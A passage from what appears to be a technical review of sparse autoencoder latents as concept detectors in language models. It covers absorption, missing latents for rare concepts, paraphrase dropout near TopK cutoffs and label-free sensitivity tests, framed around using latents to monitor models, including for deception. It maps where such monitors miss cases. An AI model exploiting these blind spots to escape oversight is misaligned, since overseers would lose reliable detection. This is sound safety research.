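The paper looks for such combinations in real dictionaries by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. A latent for Einstein split into parts for scientists, Germany and famous people, among others. The paper also compares dictionaries of different sizes for the same layer of GPT-2 small, and finds latents in the larger ones that closely resemble several latents in a smaller one.

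This shows that decoder directions share parts, but the network could still have its own feature for Einstein that lies close to "scientist". Absorption would also leave the "scientist" direction inside the Einstein latent. The three explanations have different consequences for anyone using the "scientist" latent as a detector, and the only way to find out whether it misses texts about Einstein is to check whether it fires on them.

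Matryoshka training seems to reduce this kind of merging but does not eliminate it. Bussmann and colleagues found that decoder directions overlapped less in Matryoshka SAEs than in ordinary ones. However, Martin-Linares and Ling (2026) note in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* that even latents within the same level can be redundant or combine several features. They repeatedly retrained a dictionary of about 65,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B, each time keeping only the encoder directions of the early latents that contributed most to the model's predictions. After seven rounds, 197 latents remained as a stable core. But this procedure selects latents that are useful to the model, and a latent that combines two features can be as useful as one that represents a single feature.

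## Rare concepts: missing latents and latents that drop out

An SAE can miss a rare concept for two reasons. The dictionary may have no latent for the concept, so the SAE misses every instance, or it may have a latent whose score is so close to the firing threshold that a change of wording can stop it from firing. A missing latent requires a different dictionary, but a latent that drops out may only require reading the existing dictionary differently.

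### Which concepts have a latent

Templeton and colleagues tested how completely their dictionaries covered families of concepts, such as cities and chemical elements. For each concept, they gave Claude 3 Sonnet a short prompt such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and noted the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token. Sonnet described what each latent fires on, and a person judged whether any description identified the concept, or part of it, as the most important thing. For example, a description of mid-20th-century physicists would just pass if it said "especially Richard Feynman" but fail if it said "such as Richard Feynman".

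By this test, the dictionary with 34 million latents had latents for only about 60% of London boroughs, although Sonnet could list all the boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them. Templeton and colleagues conclude that the model has many more features than they found. They are probably right, but Sonnet's ability to list the boroughs doesn't show that each borough has its own direction at the middle layer, where they trained the SAEs.

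The 60% is also not a detection rate, because a latent passes if it fires on one prompt that names the borough, regardless of whether it fires on other texts about the same place. A latent that covers only part of the concept, such as one neighbourhood of Croydon, could pass too. The test can also miss a borough's latent if it ranks sixth or has a poor description.

Other latents can still fire on a borough that has no latent of its own. Templeton and colleagues point out that a latent for large non-capital cities and one for places in New York state would together specify New York City. Someone who knew which latents to combine could use them as a detector. A general "London borough" latent might even be more reliable on boroughs without their own latents than on those with them, since no borough-specific latent can absorb its direction.

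### Frequency and dictionary size

Templeton and colleagues studied what determines whether a concept gets a latent. They took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories (elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) and counted how often each name appeared in text resembling the SAEs' training data. Common concepts nearly always had a latent, and rare ones usually did not. Larger dictionaries had latents for rarer concepts, and the frequency a concept needed to get a latent was similar in all four categories.

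Let $N$ be the number of alive latents and $f_{50}$ the frequency at which a concept is 50% likely to have a latent. In all three dictionaries, $f_{50}$ was slightly below $1/N$.

| Latents | Dead | Alive, approximately | $1/N$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million | Once per 1.0 million tokens |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million | Once per 2.7 million tokens |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 12 million | Once per 12 million tokens |

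In the largest dictionary, a concept that occurs once per 12 million tokens has a slightly better than even chance of having a latent. One that occurs once per billion tokens is 83 times rarer and probably has none. By the same rule, it would need a dictionary with about a billion alive latents to have the same chance. If 65% of latents were dead, that dictionary would need nearly three billion in total.

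Better training can prevent most dead latents. Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16 million latents on GPT-4, and only 7% were dead. They initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the others leave out. Their dictionary has about 15 million live latents, more than Anthropic's dictionary, which is twice the size. This does not show that the same frequency rule holds for GPT-4.

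Training data would have to grow as well. If a concept must appear some fixed number of times for an SAE to learn a latent for it, the data needed is proportional to the number of latents. If that number of appearances is 1,000, learning a latent for a concept that appears once per billion tokens would take a trillion tokens.

The count of alive latents is uncertain for very rare concepts. Templeton and colleagues called a latent dead if it did not fire in a sample of 10 million tokens. A latent that fires on average once per 12 million tokens would not fire in about 43% of such samples, even if it detected every occurrence of its concept. Some "dead" latents may therefore detect very rare concepts.

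The frequencies are also rough. The search matched names only when they had a space on either side, so it counted the verb "lead" as the metal and missed names followed by a comma. It also missed passages that describe a thing without naming it. Unlike elements and cities, deception can't be counted by searching for a word, so the rule gives no direct estimate of whether a dictionary has a latent for it.

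A concept may lack a latent because it is too rare for the SAE to learn one, or because it is too rare for the model to have formed a feature for it. The study also cannot separate these explanations, because the SAEs' training text closely resembled Sonnet's own. Theory supports at least part of the first explanation, since under certain assumptions larger dictionaries recover rarer features.

Rarity may have the same effect in vision models. Klotz and colleagues matched up to three latents from a 256-latent TopK dictionary to "purple underparts", an attribute that very few birds in their data have. None of the four images that activated those latents most strongly showed a bird with purple underparts. They attribute the failure to a lack of examples. This is only one case, and a dictionary of 256 latents could not give each of the 312 annotated attributes its own latent anyway. But it shows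 that a missing latent can go unnoticed, because the matching procedure always returns at least one latent, which makes a gap in the dictionary look like a poor match.

### What the reconstruction error may hide

If no latent carries a concept's direction, that direction should turn up in the reconstruction error, $e = x - \hat{x}$. Suppose an SAE reconstructs everything except the component of $x$ along a unit direction $v$. The error is then

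$$e = (v \cdot x)\,v$$

which is a linear function of the activation. A linear map fitted from $x$ to $e$ can therefore reveal directions that the SAE has failed to learn.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, fitted such maps for public dictionaries trained on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. The maps explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error. This share was lower for wider dictionaries and for those with a higher L0. Engels and colleagues take this to mean that SAEs mostly fail to learn some large subspaces.

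They also measured how the error shrinks as dictionaries grow. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with an L0 of about 60, the unexplained share of the variance for a dictionary of $W$ latents was roughly

$$0.186 + 2.708\,W^{-0.317}$$

When they added the linear prediction of the error to the reconstruction, about 0.122 of the variance remained unexplained at every width. They call this remainder nonlinear error. They attribute the part of the error that falls with width to absent features, meaning features that don't yet have a latent in the dictionary. The fitted curves give the following shares of the variance.

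| | 16,384 latents | 1,048,576 latents |
|---|---|---|
| Absent features | 12.5% | 3.3% |
| Other linear error | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Nonlinear error | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| Total unexplained | 31.1% | 21.9% |

The two constant rows rest on the assumption that the trends continue in larger dictionaries. Gao and colleagues had also found that the error seems to level off above zero, and suggested that activations may contain unstructured noise. The nonlinear part of the error seems less likely than the linear part to contain missing concepts. When Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on each part, the SAEs trained on the nonlinear part reconstructed their input less well and had less interpretable latents.

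A small share of the variance can still come from a huge number of rare concepts. A concept that occurs at one token in a billion and accounts for a tenth of the variance there adds only one ten-billionth to the average. The 3.3% for absent features could therefore come from a modest number of fairly common features or from a vast number of rare ones. A dictionary that explained nearly all the variance could still lack latents for most rare concepts.

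A monitor could instead flag inputs with unusually large reconstruction error. This needs no labels, but a large error does not identify the missing concept and can also come from noise or nonlinear structure. A larger dictionary may not help with the flagged inputs, because Engels and colleagues found that large dictionaries mostly have trouble with the same tokens as small ones.

### Training a dictionary on one subject

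Researchers can make a concept more common in the SAE's training text instead of enlarging the dictionary. Suppose one in a thousand tokens of general text comes from medical writing, and a certain disease appears only there, once per billion tokens overall. It then appears once per million tokens of medical text. If Templeton and colleagues' rule carried over, about a million alive latents would be enough, instead of a billion.

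In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) tried this with about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. Their SAEs for Gemma 2 models explained 15–20% more of the variance than the corresponding Gemma Scope dictionaries, and a linear map could predict less of the remaining error. The SAEs also had latents for specific medical concepts, such as infectious mononucleosis.

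O'Neill and colleagues changed the SAE's training text but kept the same language model, which helps answer the question that the frequency study left open. If general dictionaries lack these latents, the model must already have represented the concepts, and the general dictionaries must have missed them because of their training text.

Researchers can add to an existing general SAE. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, froze a general SAE and trained a second one, with 1,024 latents, to predict the first one's error on text from one domain. The reconstruction is the sum of the two outputs. For the language model Qwen 2.5 7B, the share of variance explained rose from 0.571 to 0.716 on chemistry, from 0.455 to 0.725 on Russian text and from 0.693 to 0.774 on United Nations debates. On general text, it changed by less than 1%.

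Retraining the whole dictionary on the debates raised the share further, to 0.850, but lowered it from 0.719 to 0.515 on general text. Koriagin and colleagues also tried a simpler method, adding 1,024 random latents to the old dictionary and training only those. This matched the second SAE's 0.774 on the debates, with slightly more latents active, so most of the benefit seems to come from training extra latents on relevant text.

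Freezing the old latents keeps their behavior unchanged, including their faults. If an old latent had taken on part of a missing feature through hedging, it will keep that part, and the new latent will learn only the rest. The new latent's direction may therefore be less accurate than if it had been trained alongside the others.

Both approaches need a large collection of text on the subject. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) use a small sample to retrieve similar passages from a general corpus. For physics, they used 9,200 tokens of research papers to retrieve 13.9 million tokens of web text, then fine-tuned a general SAE for Gemma 2B on that text.

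One study tested whether a specialised SAE had learned rarer concepts by listing the ten output tokens that each latent promotes most strongly. These lists covered more of the rare tokens in physics papers than the lists from an SAE fine-tuned on general text. This is evidence about the decoder directions, but it does not show how often the latents fire when those concepts are present.

Even within physics, ordinary training favours the more common concepts, because it minimises the average loss. Muhamed and colleagues therefore also tried a tilted loss, which gives more weight to the examples that the SAE reconstructs worst. For $n$ examples with losses $L_1, \dots, L_n$, it is

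$$\tilde{L} = \frac{1}{t}\ln\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{tL_i}\Big)$$

When $t$ is close to zero, this is roughly the average loss, and as $t$ grows, it approaches the highest loss. For losses of 1 and 3, it is about 2.0 when $t$ is near zero, 2.4 when $t = 1$ and 2.9 when $t = 10$.

Tilting increased coverage of rare tokens and produced latents that fire more often. Muhamed and colleagues describe this as giving up some precision to gain recall. But more frequent firing raises recall only if the extra cases contain the concept, and we can't tell that from how often a latent fires.

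Their most practical test used the biography classifier mentioned earlier, which predicts professions but relies on gender. All the professors in its training data were men and all the nurses were women. Muhamed and colleagues used five biographies to retrieve 8 million tokens, fine-tuned the SAEs on those tokens, and removed the latents that most affected the classifier's use of gender. Of the four groups (male and female professors and nurses), the one with the lowest accuracy scored 88.5%, compared with 76.0% using the general SAEs. After they retrained the classifier, the difference shrank to half a percentage point.

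A harsher version of the comparison gives stronger evidence that specialised training can make up for missing latents. With the general dictionaries cut to an eighth of their width, worst-group accuracy was only 48.6%. Fine-tuning the reduced dictionaries on the retrieved text raised it to 78.8%. However, all these comparisons used labelled data to choose which latents to remove.

The method also depends on the seed sample, as Muhamed and colleagues acknowledge. Five biographies are easy to find, but there may be no suitable text for a behaviour that nobody has yet observed in a model. An unrepresentative sample could also leave the same gaps in the new dictionary.

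### How a latent loses its place

In a TopK SAE, a latent that exists can still miss a case because $k$ others outrank it. If $a_i$ is the score of an active latent and $a_{(k+1)}$ is the highest score that failed to make the cut, the latent's active margin is

$$m_i = a_i - a_{(k+1)}$$

Suppose $k$ is 3 and the four highest scores are 5.0, 2.1, 1.2 and 1.1. The latent with a score of 1.2 fires with a margin of 0.1. If a change of wording raises the fourth score from 1.1 to 1.3, the latent at 1.2 drops out, although its own score has not changed. The top latent has a margin of 3.9, so it still fires.

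In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested how often latents drop out when a text is reworded. They had GPT-4o paraphrase short passages, checked by hand that the meaning stayed the same, and recorded which of the latents active on the original stayed active on the paraphrase. The share that stayed active is a form of sensitivity, which other researchers test on newly generated text.

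The TopK SAEs were trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small with every combination of three widths and three values of $k$. The table averages over the widths and covers only the latents classed as rare. A text counts as near the cutoff if the lowest score kept is less than 0.01 above the highest score dropped.

| Active budget $k$ | Sensitivity of rare latents | Texts near the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.645 | 10% |
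| 64 | 0.591 | 27% |
| 128 | 0.497 | 54% |

Width made little difference to average sensitivity, which was 0.575 with 3,072 latents, 0.589 with 6,144 and 0.570 with 12,288. Raising $k$ improved reconstruction, so someone comparing the dictionaries by reconstruction error would have chosen the ones with the least stable latents.

Scores lie closer together further down the ranking, so a higher $k$ puts the cutoff where the gaps between scores are smaller. The margin, or distance from the cutoff, also predicted which latents would drop out. When Huang and colleagues sorted cases into eight groups by margin, the dropout rate was 94.1% in the group closest to the cutoff and 0.6% in the group furthest from it. The margin's AUC for predicting dropout was 0.73 at layer 8 and between 0.75 and 0.85 at six other layers.

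Competition may not explain all of this. These SAEs also set negative scores to zero after the cut, and Huang and colleagues note that at high $k$ the lowest score to make the cut is often negative, so a latent can make the cut without firing. The eight groups seem to include such latents, because they contain 37,756 cases in total, almost exactly 128 for each of 295 pairs of texts. The 94.1% may therefore overstate how often a latent that fires drops out.

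Any detector with a cutoff will be unstable on cases near it. This pattern also appeared in a JumpReLU dictionary for Gemma 2 9B, where latents do not compete. Latents dropped out in 61.8% of the cases closest to the threshold, compared with 1.5% of those furthest away.

### Why lower sensitivity can go with higher recall

The sensitivity figures do not show that a low $k$ is safer for a monitor, because sensitivity covers only texts on which the latent already fires. Raising $k$ can let a latent fire on weaker cases, where it is more likely to stop firing when someone rewords the text.

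Suppose 100 passages contain a concept. With a strict cutoff, the latent fires on 30 passages that express it strongly and on 80% of their paraphrases. With a looser cutoff, it also fires on 40 weaker passages, and it catches 90% of the paraphrases of the strong passages and 40% of those of the weaker ones. Loosening the cutoff lowers sensitivity from 80% to 61% but raises recall from 30% to 70%.

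The first-letter tests are consistent with this, since latents tended to have higher recall at a higher L0. The comparison is not exact, because Huang and colleagues used separately trained dictionaries, with different latents, for each value of $k$. Still, their result shows that a larger $k$ makes the average firing less stable, not that it makes a latent miss more of its concept.

A paraphrase may also remove what a latent detects. One paraphrase changed a brother's "favorite" color to his "most cherished" color. A latent for the word "favorite" should drop out there. Huang and colleagues accept that some latents track wording, so not every dropout is a mistake.

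Their test also differs from ordinary use, where the SAE runs on each token separately. They averaged the activations over all the tokens of a passage and ran the SAE on the average. Because the encoder is linear before the cutoff, a latent's score on the average is the average of its scores. If a latent scores 10 on one token of a 64-token passage and −0.2 on each of the others, its average score is −0.04 and it does not fire. A latent that fires on a single mention can therefore drop out before the paraphrase is tested, while latents that respond weakly to many tokens remain.

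### How rare the rare latents were

Huang and colleagues classed a latent as rare if it fired on between 0.5% and 5% of activations. Even a latent that fires on 0.5% of tokens is far more common than most of the concepts discussed above, and 60,000 times as common as a concept that appears once per 12 million tokens.

In the widest dictionary, 2,599 latents met this definition, 511 were more common, and 24 fired on at least half of the activations. The remaining 8,758, about 74% of the alive latents, were rarer still. Huang and colleagues left them out because they had too few cases to measure.

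The results do not show that latents become steadily less stable as they get rarer. At $k = 128$, sensitivity in the widest dictionary was 0.585 for the rare group, 0.617 for the middle group and 0.956 for the most common one. In dictionaries trained on 1 million tokens instead of 10 million, the rare group did better than the middle one. The evidence supports the margin better than frequency as an explanation for stability, and a latent for a very rare concept could have a large margin whenever that concept appears.

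The absolute figures are also uncertain. The score of 0.585 comes from 148 pairs of texts, in which rare latents were active about 900 times. On a larger set of 1,712 pairs, the same dictionaries scored 0.467.

### Keeping latents above the cutoff

Huang and colleagues used the margin to design a repair. During training, they show the SAE pairs of passages with the same meaning. For each latent that is active on the original $x$, they add a penalty if its score on the paraphrase $x'$ does not clearly exceed those of the latents just below the cutoff:

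$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} = \lambda \cdot \text{average over } i \text{ of } \max\big(0,\ \gamma - (a_i(x') - B(x'))\big)$$

Here $B(x')$ is a smoothed average of the eight highest scores below the cutoff, $\gamma$ is the required lead, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

On texts not used to choose these settings, the sensitivity of rare latents rose by 8.83 percentage points, from 0.467 to 0.555, and reconstruction hardly changed. Simply training the SAE to widen the gap at the cutoff halved the share of texts near the cutoff, but the reconstruction error quadrupled, about a quarter of the alive latents died and rare latents became less sensitive.

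The ranking penalty raised sensitivity by 1.7 points in Qwen 2.5 1.5B, where it was already 0.929, but in Gemma 2 9B sensitivity fell from 0.647 to 0.639. Huang and colleagues suggest that the penalty had less to correct in Gemma because fewer texts were near the cutoff.

Much of the gain on GPT-2 may come from latents that fire more readily on everything. In another test, the share of rare latents that stayed active on the true paraphrase rose from 0.690 to 0.755, but the share active on a paraphrase of unrelated text also rose, from 0.452 to 0.507. The gap between the two grew by only about one point. Huang and colleagues report from a separate audit that false positives on unrelated text stayed low. Even so, judged by the gap, the penalty did little to help latents distinguish the concept from other things, which a monitor needs them to do.

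When a latent's score only falls below the cutoff, a simpler remedy is to read the score before the cutoff is applied. Gao and colleagues did this in their single-latent tests, so dropouts at the cutoff did not count against their latents. A user can then set a separate threshold for each latent, but lowering it will bring more false positives, and choosing it well requires labelled examples. Reading the raw score would help less with absorption, which lowers the score itself, and cannot help with a concept that has no latent.

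## Label-free tests of how reliably a latent fires

Without labelled inputs for a concept, researchers can have a language model write texts that should activate a latent, and check whether they do. They can also look for signs of absorption in the dictionary itself, or edit a text in a way that should preserve the concept and check whether the latent still fires.

### Writing new texts from old ones

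Tian and colleagues tested latents from a Gemma Scope dictionary with about a million latents, for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Run the SAE on 2 million tokens of text and collect 15 passages that activate the latent. Ten are the passages with the strongest activations, and five are a random draw that favours stronger ones. Each passage contains the activating token and ten tokens on either side.
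2. Show the 15 passages to the language model GPT-4.1-mini, with the activating tokens marked, and ask for ten new passages of the same kind.
3. Run the SAE on the new passages.
4. Count the share that activate the latent. This share is its sensitivity.

The language model is not given a description of the latent. If it wrote passages from a description and the latent did not fire, the cause could be either the latent or the description. In early trials, adding automatically generated descriptions made the new passages less likely to activate the latent, apparently because the descriptions were too general.

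A latent is tested only if at least 15 passages in the 2 million tokens activate it and at least 90% of those passages still activate it after shortening. Tian and colleagues sampled 10,000 latents, of which 2,061 met both conditions.

Most of these latents scored well, but of the 1,347 with an automatic interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 of those had 0.2 or less. Chance explains few of these cases. If the texts are independent, a latent with a true sensitivity of 0.9 has a 0.16% chance of firing on five or fewer of ten similar texts, so if all 1,347 latents were that sensitive, about two would score that low. Ten texts are too few to measure any one latent precisely, since a latent with a true sensitivity of 0.8 has an 11% chance of firing on all ten.

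The low scores could also come from badly written passages. To check this, annotators compared 102 texts with passages that activate a latent, without knowing where each text came from. The set consisted of 62 generated texts that had failed to activate their latent, 24 real activating passages and 16 texts written for other latents. The annotators rated 79% of the failed texts and 83% of the real passages as indistinguishable from the activating passages. They rated all 16 texts written for other latents as unrelated or only weakly related.

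So most of the failures were on texts that a person would expect to activate the latent. A few probably come from the format of the generated texts. In about 30% of these texts, at most five tokens came before the word that should activate the latent, and latents failed more often on them. Eight well-interpretable latents had a sensitivity of zero, and for three of them the short preceding context may be the reason.

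### Why sensitivity is not recall

In the toy example of absorption, the parent latent fires on 80% of the inputs that contain its concept and never on the other 20%, so none of its 15 example passages can come from that 20%. A language model that imitates those passages will write only the kinds of passage that the latent already detects. Sensitivity will therefore be close to 100%, even though recall is 80%.

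Tian and colleagues' prompt makes this more likely because it instructs the language model to write passages that vary only in the ways the examples vary. This keeps the new passages similar to the old ones, but it also steers the model away from absorbed cases. They describe absorption as a special case of poor sensitivity, but their test can detect it only when the language model happens to write an absorbed case.

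The opposite error occurs when the generated texts are broader than what the latent tracks. Suppose a latent detects every mention of a French river, and its examples mention the Seine, the Loire and the Rhône. If the language model also writes about the Danube and the Thames, the latent will not fire on those passages, and its measured sensitivity will be low even though it has missed no French river. A human check may not catch this, because a passage about the Danube can look much like one about the Loire. The passages would be real misses if the latent had been named "European rivers".

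To put both errors in one formula, let $m$ be the share of the concept's cases that the latent covers at all, and $s$ the probability that it fires on a case it covers. Let $q$ be the share of generated texts that contain the concept but fall in the part the latent never detects, and $r$ the share that don't contain the concept. If the generated cases are as easy as natural ones, and the latent is silent on texts without the concept, then

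$$\text{sensitivity} = s\,(1 - q - r), \qquad \text{recall} = s\,m$$

The table applies this to the toy example, where $s = 1$ and $m = 0.8$.

| Generated texts | $q$ | $r$ | Sensitivity | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the kinds of case in the examples | 0 | 0 | 100% | 80% |
| Spread over the whole concept | 0.2 | 0 | 80% | 80% |
| Partly outside the concept | 0 | 0.3 | 70% | 80% |

Sensitivity therefore doesn't estimate recall, and in general it is neither an upper nor a lower bound on recall. If the language model writes only about cases that the latent covers, recall equals sensitivity times $m$, so sensitivity is an upper bound. But nobody can confirm that the model does so without knowing which cases the latent covers. In practice, a low score is a useful warning, and the latent may still miss much of the concept when the score is high.

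Small gaps are hard to find even if the language model writes about the whole concept. If absorbed words make up 1% of the concept's cases, ten generated texts have a 90% chance of containing none of them. The examples are also skewed towards strong activations, so the generated texts probably contain few of the weak or passing mentions that a latent is most likely to miss.

The language model's judgement replaces labels here, even though the model isn't given a labelling task. It infers what the 15 passages have in common, and every text it writes counts as a positive example.

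### Which latents the test leaves out

Requiring 15 passages in 2 million tokens excludes latents that fire less often than about once per 133,000 tokens. A latent for a concept that appears once per 12 million tokens would average 0.17 passages in the sample. The test therefore provides no evidence about the rare concepts that only large dictionaries can represent.

The requirement that shortened passages still activate the latent removes even more latents. In a comparison of Gemma Scope dictionaries, it excluded 51% of the latents Tian and colleagues evaluated at a width of about 65,000 and 79% at about a million. Some of these latents may need more than ten tokens of context, which matters for monitoring because a latent for deception might need a whole conversation. Others may fire so close to their threshold that a small change turns them off, in which case the filter removes some of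 the least reliable latents.

Tian and colleagues also tested 112 smaller SAEs from SAEBench. With the filter, the SAEs' average sensitivity rose from 0.830 to 0.983. Neither figure is clearly right, because the lower one includes failures caused by shortening and the higher one leaves out latents that may be unreliable.

### Width and the active budget

In the Gemma Scope dictionaries, average sensitivity fell from 0.92 to 0.94 at a width of about 65,000 to between 0.85 and 0.87 at about a million. The decline remained when Tian and colleagues adjusted for how often latents fire and when they changed the filter's cutoff. They also report that sensitivity declines with width in all seven types of SAE from SAEBench, including Matryoshka SAEs.

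Among the smaller dictionaries, though, the filter removed most of the difference in sensitivity. Before filtering, average sensitivity on Gemma 2 2B was 0.918 with about 4,000 latents, 0.875 with 16,000, and 0.776 to 0.893 with 65,000, depending on the type of dictionary. After filtering, it was 0.984, 0.982, and 0.978 to 0.986. The strong evidence that sensitivity declines with dictionary size among latents that pass the filter therefore comes from the very wide dictionaries.

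By contrast, Huang and colleagues found in their study of paraphrases that a larger active budget $k$ lowered the sensitivity of rare latents and that width had little effect. The studies differ in several ways.

| | Tian and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main dictionaries | JumpReLU, 65,000 to 1 million latents, Gemma 2 2B | TopK, 3,072 to 12,288 latents, GPT-2 small |
| New texts | Written from 15 examples | Paraphrases of one passage |
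| SAE input | Each token's activation | Average activation over the passage |
| Latents included | At least 15 passages in 2 million tokens, plus the shortening filter | Active on 0.5% to 5% of activations |
| Effect of more latents | Lower sensitivity | Almost none |
| Effect of more active latents per input | Slightly higher sensitivity | Lower sensitivity |

The results on width conflict less than they appear to, because the main experiments cover different ranges. Huang and colleagues also compared two widths on Gemma 2 9B with $k$ fixed at 64. Going from 16,384 latents to 65,536 lowered the sensitivity of rare latents from 0.672 to 0.647, while the share of texts near the cutoff stayed the same. Tian and colleagues found a decline of about 0.07 over a sixteenfold increase, or about 0.035 per quadrupling, which is not far from the 0.025 drop on Gemma. Width may have a small effect of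 its own that was too weak to show up clearly on GPT-2.

The disagreement about the number of active latents is harder to explain. It is more likely to arise because the studies count different activations than because of competition between latents in TopK SAEs alone. Tian and colleagues start mainly from a latent's strongest activations, which are usually far above any cutoff, while Huang and colleagues also count the weaker ones that appear when more latents are allowed to be active. Competition is probably not the whole reason, because Tian and colleagues saw sensitivity generally rise with L0 across several types of SAE, although those results were noisy.

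### Comparing the encoder with the decoder

Absorption can leave a trace in a latent's weights. In the toy example, the parent latent's encoder points along $p - c$, so the latent does not fire when the child is present, but its decoder still points along $p$. The cosine similarity between the encoder and decoder is 0.71. In their hedging paper, Chanin and colleagues call this asymmetry characteristic of absorption. It can be measured from the weights alone, so it would be a convenient way to find latents that may be affected.

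Unfortunately, absorption can occur with almost no asymmetry. If the child feature is $t$ times as strong as the parent, the encoder only needs to point along $p - c/t$ to score zero when both are present. Its similarity to the decoder is then

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 1/t^2}}$$

For "short", the absorbing latent's direction had a component perpendicular to the parent that was about eight times as large as its component along the parent. With $t = 8$, the similarity is 0.99, but the parent latent still misses every case of the child.

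A perfectly reliable latent can have a much lower similarity. Suppose two features have directions $u$ and $v$ with a cosine similarity of 0.6. To detect $u$ without firing on $v$ alone, a latent's encoder can point along $u - 0.6v$. The latent scores 0.64 whether $u$ occurs alone or with $v$, so it never misses $u$, but the encoder's cosine similarity to a decoder pointing along $u$ is only 0.8.

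Real dictionaries are often this asymmetric. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) reports an average similarity of about 0.8 in Gemma Scope dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B, falling to about 0.55 in early layers. It reports still lower values in Llama Scope, a similar collection for Llama 3.1 8B. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found an average of 0.57 in SAEs trained on numerical representations of texts. Latents that closely resembled other latents tended to have lower similarity, as the example with $u$ and $v$ would predict. Low similarity is therefore a weak sign of absorption, and it can't be used to estimate how many cases a latent misses.

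Forcing the encoder and decoder to match doesn't solve the problem either. *Broken Latents*, a follow-up to the first work on absorption, reports that SAEs with this restriction, called tied SAEs, avoided absorption in toy models with at least as many latents as features. On Gemma 2 2B, they still showed something similar. A toy model with 20 features and only five latents suggested why. One feature was present whenever either of two others was, and the latents for those two each took on part of it, even though the encoder and decoder weights were perfectly symmetric.

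These two mixed latents did differ from a clean latent in their activation histograms, which had four peaks instead of one. The mixed latents fired strongly when their main feature was present and weakly when only the shared feature was. Extra peaks might also reveal partial absorption, in which the parent latent fires at a fraction of its usual strength. They can't reveal complete absorption, because the latent's activation is then zero, just as it is when the concept is absent.

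A training method that used these peaks recovered correct latents in the toy models, but it has not yet worked well on real language models, probably because their peaks are not clearly separate. Features that form a circle can also produce several peaks without any absorption, so peaks also suggest absorption but don't prove it.

### Searching for latents with the same effect

The standard absorption measurement in Chanin and colleagues' earlier paper starts from a probe trained on labelled words, so it can't be used to search a dictionary for absorption of concepts that nobody has labelled. An automatic search would need another way to connect the general latent with the specific one.

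Related latents might be found without labels by comparing their effects on the model. The "starts with S" latent and the "short" latent never fire on the same token, but both make the model more likely to answer that a word starts with S. The search sets each latent to zero on tokens where it fires and records how the latents of an SAE at a later layer change. It flags pairs of latents that cause similar changes but never fire together. The "short" latent should also affect some later latents that the "starts with S" latent does not, such as those for the word's meaning.

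When researchers tried this on Gemma 2 2B, the similarity scores did not separate absorption from other pairs. They had hoped to see two clusters of scores but found only one, and pairs that looked like absorption appeared at both ends of the range.

Some flagged pairs seemed unrelated, perhaps because their effects were similar by chance. Others had not fired together in about a million ordinary prompts, but did once someone wrote a suitable one. Latents for single tokens also caused false alarms. For example, latents for "Barack" and "Obama" never fire on the same token, but they can have similar effects because both words refer to the same person. Ordinary splitting should cause false alarms too, since latents for lower-case and capital L also have similar effects and never fire together.

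The search can also miss real absorption. If the later SAE has absorbed "starts with S" in the same way, zeroing the "short" latent turns off only the later "short" latent, and zeroing the general latent turns off only the later general one, so the two effects don't overlap.

At best, this search produces a list of pairs to investigate. If someone confirmed absorption in some of them, the cases involved would set a minimum on the number of misses but not a maximum, because the search could have overlooked other pairs and latents also miss cases for other reasons.

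### Adding an adjective

If a latent stands for "shovel", it should fire on the word "shovel" in both "This is a shovel" and "This is a yellow shovel". A yellow shovel is a shovel by definition, so this test needs neither labels nor a language model's judgement to establish that the concept is present in both sentences.

In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) built 200 such sequences, adding up to five adjectives to each noun. They recorded which latents fired on the noun at first and which of those stopped firing after adjectives were added. Typically, 20% to 60% stopped firing, and the share grew with each adjective. The pattern was broadly similar in models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

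This is not a miss rate, because many latents that fire on "shovel" do not represent shovels. One might respond to nouns that come directly after "a", so it should stop firing when "yellow" comes between them. The latents that stopped firing also had slightly lower interpretability scores than those that stayed active. To find actual misses, a researcher would have to look only at latents whose agreed concept is still present after the edit. Each failure to fire would then be a definite miss, but the rate would apply to these short artificial sentences, not to ordinary text.

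Absorption, in which a latent for a more specific combination takes over from the general one, is one possible cause. Bolik and colleagues doubt that it is the main cause, because Matryoshka SAEs, which have less absorption, lost latents in much the same way. They also looked at the encoder's scores for lost latents that had been active at earlier layers. On the noun, about 80% of these scores were close to zero rather than strongly negative, which they interpret as the latent's direction disappearing rather than something suppressing it. But the absorbed parent latent in the toy example also scores exactly zero, so this does not rule out absorption, and the comparison with Matryoshka SAEs is better evidence.

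### Tests that start from a description

A description can cover cases on which the latent has never fired, unlike a set of example passages. The description "starts with S" includes "short" whether or not the latent fires on it. So a test based on descriptions can find absorbed cases if the description is right.

Some researchers have a language model write texts that fit the latent's description, then count how many activate the latent. The result depends on which cases the language model generates. Others have a language model pick out matching passages from an existing collection of text. If that collection is a random sample, the share of matching passages on which the latent fires directly estimates recall for the described concept. In this second method the language model supplies all the labels, so its errors affect the estimate.

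For rare concepts, even a good judge can make recall look far too low. The latent in the first section's worked example fires on 60 of the 100 inputs with its concept and on 3 of the other 9,900. Suppose the judge accepts 95% of the inputs with the concept and 1% of the rest, independently of whether the latent fires. It then accepts 95 inputs with the concept and 99 without it. The latent fires on about 57 of these 194, so its recall appears to be 29% instead of 60%.

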